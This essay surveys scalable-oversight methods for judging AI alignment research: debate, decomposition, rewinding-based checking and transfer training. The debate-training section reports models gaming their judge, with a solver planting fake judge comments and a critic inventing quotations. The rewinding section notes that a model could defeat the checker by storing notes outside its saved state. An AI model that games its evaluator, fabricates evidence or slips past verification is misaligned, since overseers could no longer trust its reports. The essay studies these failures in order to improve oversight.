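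Faulty answer keys are common in physics tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists blamed the question, the key or the grader in 148 of 152 cases and the model in four. One grader rejected P/(3√6) because the key gave √6P/18, which is the same quantity. The proportion is high partly because the team looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and a capable model will fail every time if the key is wrong. Even so, a company that relied on the original scores would have badly underestimated these models.

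Automatically siding with the stronger system instead would be a mistake, because Astra, without web search, wrongly dismissed two of the 50 problems as impossible. Re-examining only the disagreements also misses any error that the specialist and the system share, and counts it as a correct answer. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

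A correct number may also come from a method that avoids the analysis the question was meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of bisection, which finds a number by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. Every step can be correct, so a checker looking for faulty steps may find none. AI judges tend to miss such shortcuts on problems they could not solve themselves.

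The physicists could still recognise the right answer by redoing the calculation once a disagreement showed them where to look. Several proposed remedies for hard judgements are meant to recreate that situation by directing a limited checker to one small point that it can settle.

### How much experiments can do

Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues because he thinks people can evaluate much of alignment research as they evaluate other science. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In the easiest cases, they track a number, such as a model's error rate. In sciences such as biology, they also have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what it means, but new experiments can prove them wrong. Formal methods, including both ordinary mathematics and machine-checked proofs, also help. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much thinking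 about the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they often still disagree.

Carlsmith expects developers to make a lot of progress through experiments. His immediate goal is an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which should be easier to evaluate than a vastly superhuman one. He is cautiously optimistic that this will not require major conceptual advances. Automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on the checking methods, such as comparing forms of debate or studying what happens inside a model when it gives a false answer. The improved methods would help people evaluate the conceptual work. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the problem, since they want AI research they can trust in medicine and engineering as well.

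Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that experiments involve more judgement than this suggests. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the result. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) is partly conceptual, because somebody has to fit the evidence together. They disagree mainly about how much judgement will remain after the experiments and whether people can manage it.

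Carlsmith seems right to start with the easier work, since there is no reason to leave it undone. His plan is weakest at the step from easier questions to harder ones. Researchers need questions with known answers to test a checking method. As he acknowledges, these are harder to find in philosophy or political debate, where people would most need the method.

### Who checks the safety argument

*Automation collapse* examines what is left for people to do in three arrangements. In the first, people design a method for producing safe AI systems and use AI only to fill in details. In the second, AI agents invent the method and people judge it by experimental results. In the third, people also read and check the agents' reasoning about why the method works.

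The essay's main claim is that relying on experimental results saves people less work than it appears to. For instance, in the study that had agents reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, the agents proposed 1,601 training methods and an evaluator scored them. To conclude that the winning method made a model safe, a developer would need to explain why an unsafe model could not have achieved the same score, even after so many attempts. That explanation would be a safety argument covering the agents, their tools and the tests, and people would have to scrutinise it as closely as they would a method they had designed themselves.

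Reading the agents' reasoning avoids this but brings back the original difficulty. Suppose an agent tries thousands of rewordings of a harmless request until a generally well-behaved model does something bad, and reports this as evidence that the model is misaligned. The behaviour is real, but that wording might never occur in ordinary use. To decide how much the result matters, people would need to understand in detail how the agent found it.

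The essay accepts that automation could greatly speed up progress, but an agent that produces a hundred times as many methods does not reduce the work of justifying the tests. The essay recommends looking for a simpler arrangement that does the same job. For example, if agents can reliably find situations in which a model misbehaves, a developer could train one model specifically to look for them. That model would be easier to analyse than an agent free to design its own research, and a weaker model might be enough.

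### Splitting a judgement into parts

Decomposition divides a hard question into smaller ones until people can answer each, then combines the answers. The company could split "Should we use this method?" into whether the reported runs took place, whether both methods were trained for the same length of time, how the gain changed across three model sizes, and what that trend implies for a much larger model. People can settle most of these from records or experiments. The last still needs judgement, but it is narrower than the original question.

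Breaking work into parts favours honest work if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole and know how the parts fit together. Carlsmith doubts that the first condition always holds. He thinks a large team of ordinary online workers would struggle to evaluate new work in string theory, however finely it was divided. The second condition can fail even when every part is easy to judge. If a conclusion needs 20 claims to be true and each has a 98 per cent chance, the conclusion's probability could be anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent. It depends on whether the claims tend to fail separately or together, which may be unknown in a safety assessment.

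Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. The agent's score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies. People could then read everything the assessment relied on. But the score rewards preserving the original conclusions, including any mistaken ones.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) shows how far decomposition can reduce the work under favourable conditions. It considers a calculation that combines a very large number of small judgements. The AI system first makes every judgement and commits to its list of answers. It then proves that the final result follows from that list. The checker makes a few randomly chosen judgements itself and compares them with the answers on the list.

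This works only for results that would stay the same if a small share of the judgements changed. If such a result is wrong, many of the listed answers must be wrong, and a small random sample will probably include a wrong one. The checker also restores the AI system to a saved state before each question, so the system cannot adjust its answers to fit earlier ones. A system that could store notes outside that state would defeat this precaution.

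In a trial, a simple program that recognises handwritten digits made the judgements. The checker needed a median of about 76 judgements to verify calculations that used up to 67 million, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. Unlike debate, the procedure does not require any of the AI systems to be truthful.

Many research arguments do not meet the condition, because one false step invalidates them. The procedure also treats the checker's judgements as correct. If people are systematically wrong about the parts, they will confirm a wrong conclusion with great confidence.

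### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker AI model decides which is right. Like refereed delegation, debate is meant to narrow a large disagreement to a point that a weak judge can settle. Suppose one system defends the four-point gain and the other says that the scoring script is faulty. The defender replies that the script counts every answer. The critic points to the line that removes blank answers, and the judge settles the dispute by running that line on a single blank answer, without having to understand the rest of the paper.

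The true answer wins a debate if one side argues for it, can find the flaw in a false argument, and can narrow the dispute to a point that the judge gets right. Recent experiments suggest that these conditions hold only sometimes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people with no expertise in the subject. In experiments with 507 participants, people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

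The improvement from debate is encouraging but smaller than it looks. The study was designed so that about half of the participants held a mistaken general view of the topic. Setting their views aside and guessing at random would have brought participants to 50 per cent, which accounts for more than half of the rise. Groups that combined their judgements by weighted voting did better, going from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, possibly by chance.

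Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming problems and visual puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and the weaker model judged it. In three pairs, debate improved the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points, compared with hearing only from the proposer. Debate had no clear effect in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections instead of testing them.

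Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a principal can check both conditions before relying on debate. The principal can also save money by using a single criticism, which helped as much as a longer exchange.

### Training models to debate

A debate that informs the judge may stop doing so once a developer trains the models to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge saw only the solution in one version, while in another it also saw a criticism from a second copy of the model, which received a higher reward when the solver received a lower one.

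Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained comments written as though they came from the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that figure and the peak without a critic. The stable accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

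But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues limited its length. They think this probably happens by default. The limits they tested, up to 150 words, leave little room to explain a subtle error. They had also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did, because it got more reward for objecting. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. These results come from mathematics, where a judge can at least try to work out the answer, and persuasion may count for more on questions with less clear-cut answers.

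### The gap between judge and debaters

As AI systems improve, the gap in ability between them and their judges may grow. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how this gap affects debate, using the Elo ratings that rank chess players. At a gap of 400 points, the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. Debate was estimated to succeed 51.7 per cent of the time at that gap, and less often when the supervised systems were stronger. The models are now out of date, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

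A developer might keep each gap small by having every generation of AI supervise the next, but then every step has to work. Even if each step had a 95 per cent chance of success, a chain of ten would succeed only about 60 per cent of the time.

The judge's quality seems to matter as well as the size of the gap between judge and model. Wang planned two comparisons in advance to separate these factors. In both, the judge with the larger advantage over the model was fooled sooner, apparently because it was the worse judge. With only 12 combinations of judge and model, Wang could not fully separate them. Until someone does, a principal should measure both how often its judge accepts wrong answers and how far the judge lags behind the producer.

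### Obfuscated arguments

The most serious theoretical problem for debate is the obfuscated argument, in which a false claim rests on so many steps that nobody can find the flawed one. Suppose a debater supports a false conclusion with 100 smaller claims, 99 of them true. The honest opponent knows that the conclusion is false, perhaps from an experiment, but not which smaller claim is false. If it must challenge one, it has a 1 per cent chance of choosing correctly. Otherwise, the judge examines a true claim and sides with the dishonest debater. Such arguments also arose in earlier debate experiments without anyone planning them.

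*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing who has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

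In the example, the estimator can give every claim a 99 per cent chance of being true. If one of the 100 claims is false and neither side knows which, the prover has no good reason to dispute any particular estimate. But the argument needs every claim to be true, so the small doubts about each claim are together enough to defeat it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation.

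The protocol also rejects some sound arguments. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims hardly affect the conclusion. An argument that needs only 80 of 100 tests to pass may be stable, but one that needs all 100 is not. The protocol rejects unstable arguments as a precaution, because it provides no way to tell the true ones from the false.

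An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake, and all three co-authored the July 2026 version.

Bowkis and colleagues see a further obstacle to using debate for safety assessments. The original form of debate breaks a claim into deductive steps, so the judge knows what follows if each step is true. But a safety assessment combines uncertain findings that may depend on one another in unknown ways, so two honest debaters could agree about every study and still not know how much confidence the studies justify together.

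### Training on tasks that people can check

Another approach is to train AI systems on tasks where people or programs can check the answers, in the hope that the skill transfers to tasks where they cannot. For example, a developer who wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest could reward it for correctly predicting the results of existing honesty tests. This helps only if learning to predict those results also makes the agent good at designing better tests. If the existing tests do not measure honesty well, the agent will learn to predict flawed results.

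*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on mathematics and programming with training on open-ended requests. Training on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. But when the reward came from a program that checked answers, performance on open-ended tasks stopped improving early. Further gains required a reward model, which scores responses and reflects the preferences in its training data. The developer is then again rewarding work for looking good to a judge, which is the problem that transfer from checkable tasks was supposed to avoid.

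Theoretical physics may offer another example of limited transfer. Chandra and colleagues found agents nearly perfect at definite calculations but much less useful for deciding what to calculate. In their experience, agents asked to suggest new problems focus on uninteresting details, and they are poor at switching to a simpler question when the original is too hard. These are impressions that Chandra and colleagues did not try to measure, and other physicists may have had better results.

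Transfer is difficult to measure because nobody can grade the task that matters, which is also why people want to rely on transfer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems solved after the agent's training data ends. A principal could collect 200 training methods that looked promising in small experiments and have since been tried on large models by other companies. It would show the agent only the early evidence and ask which methods would work at scale. Scoring the forecasts against what happened would let the principal see whether agents trained on checkable tasks forecast better than others.

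Good results would justify relying more on the agent for similar decisions, such as whether to adopt the method behind the four-point gain. They would be weaker evidence for trusting its judgment about a new kind of AI system, because every question in the test is about something people have already tried and survived.
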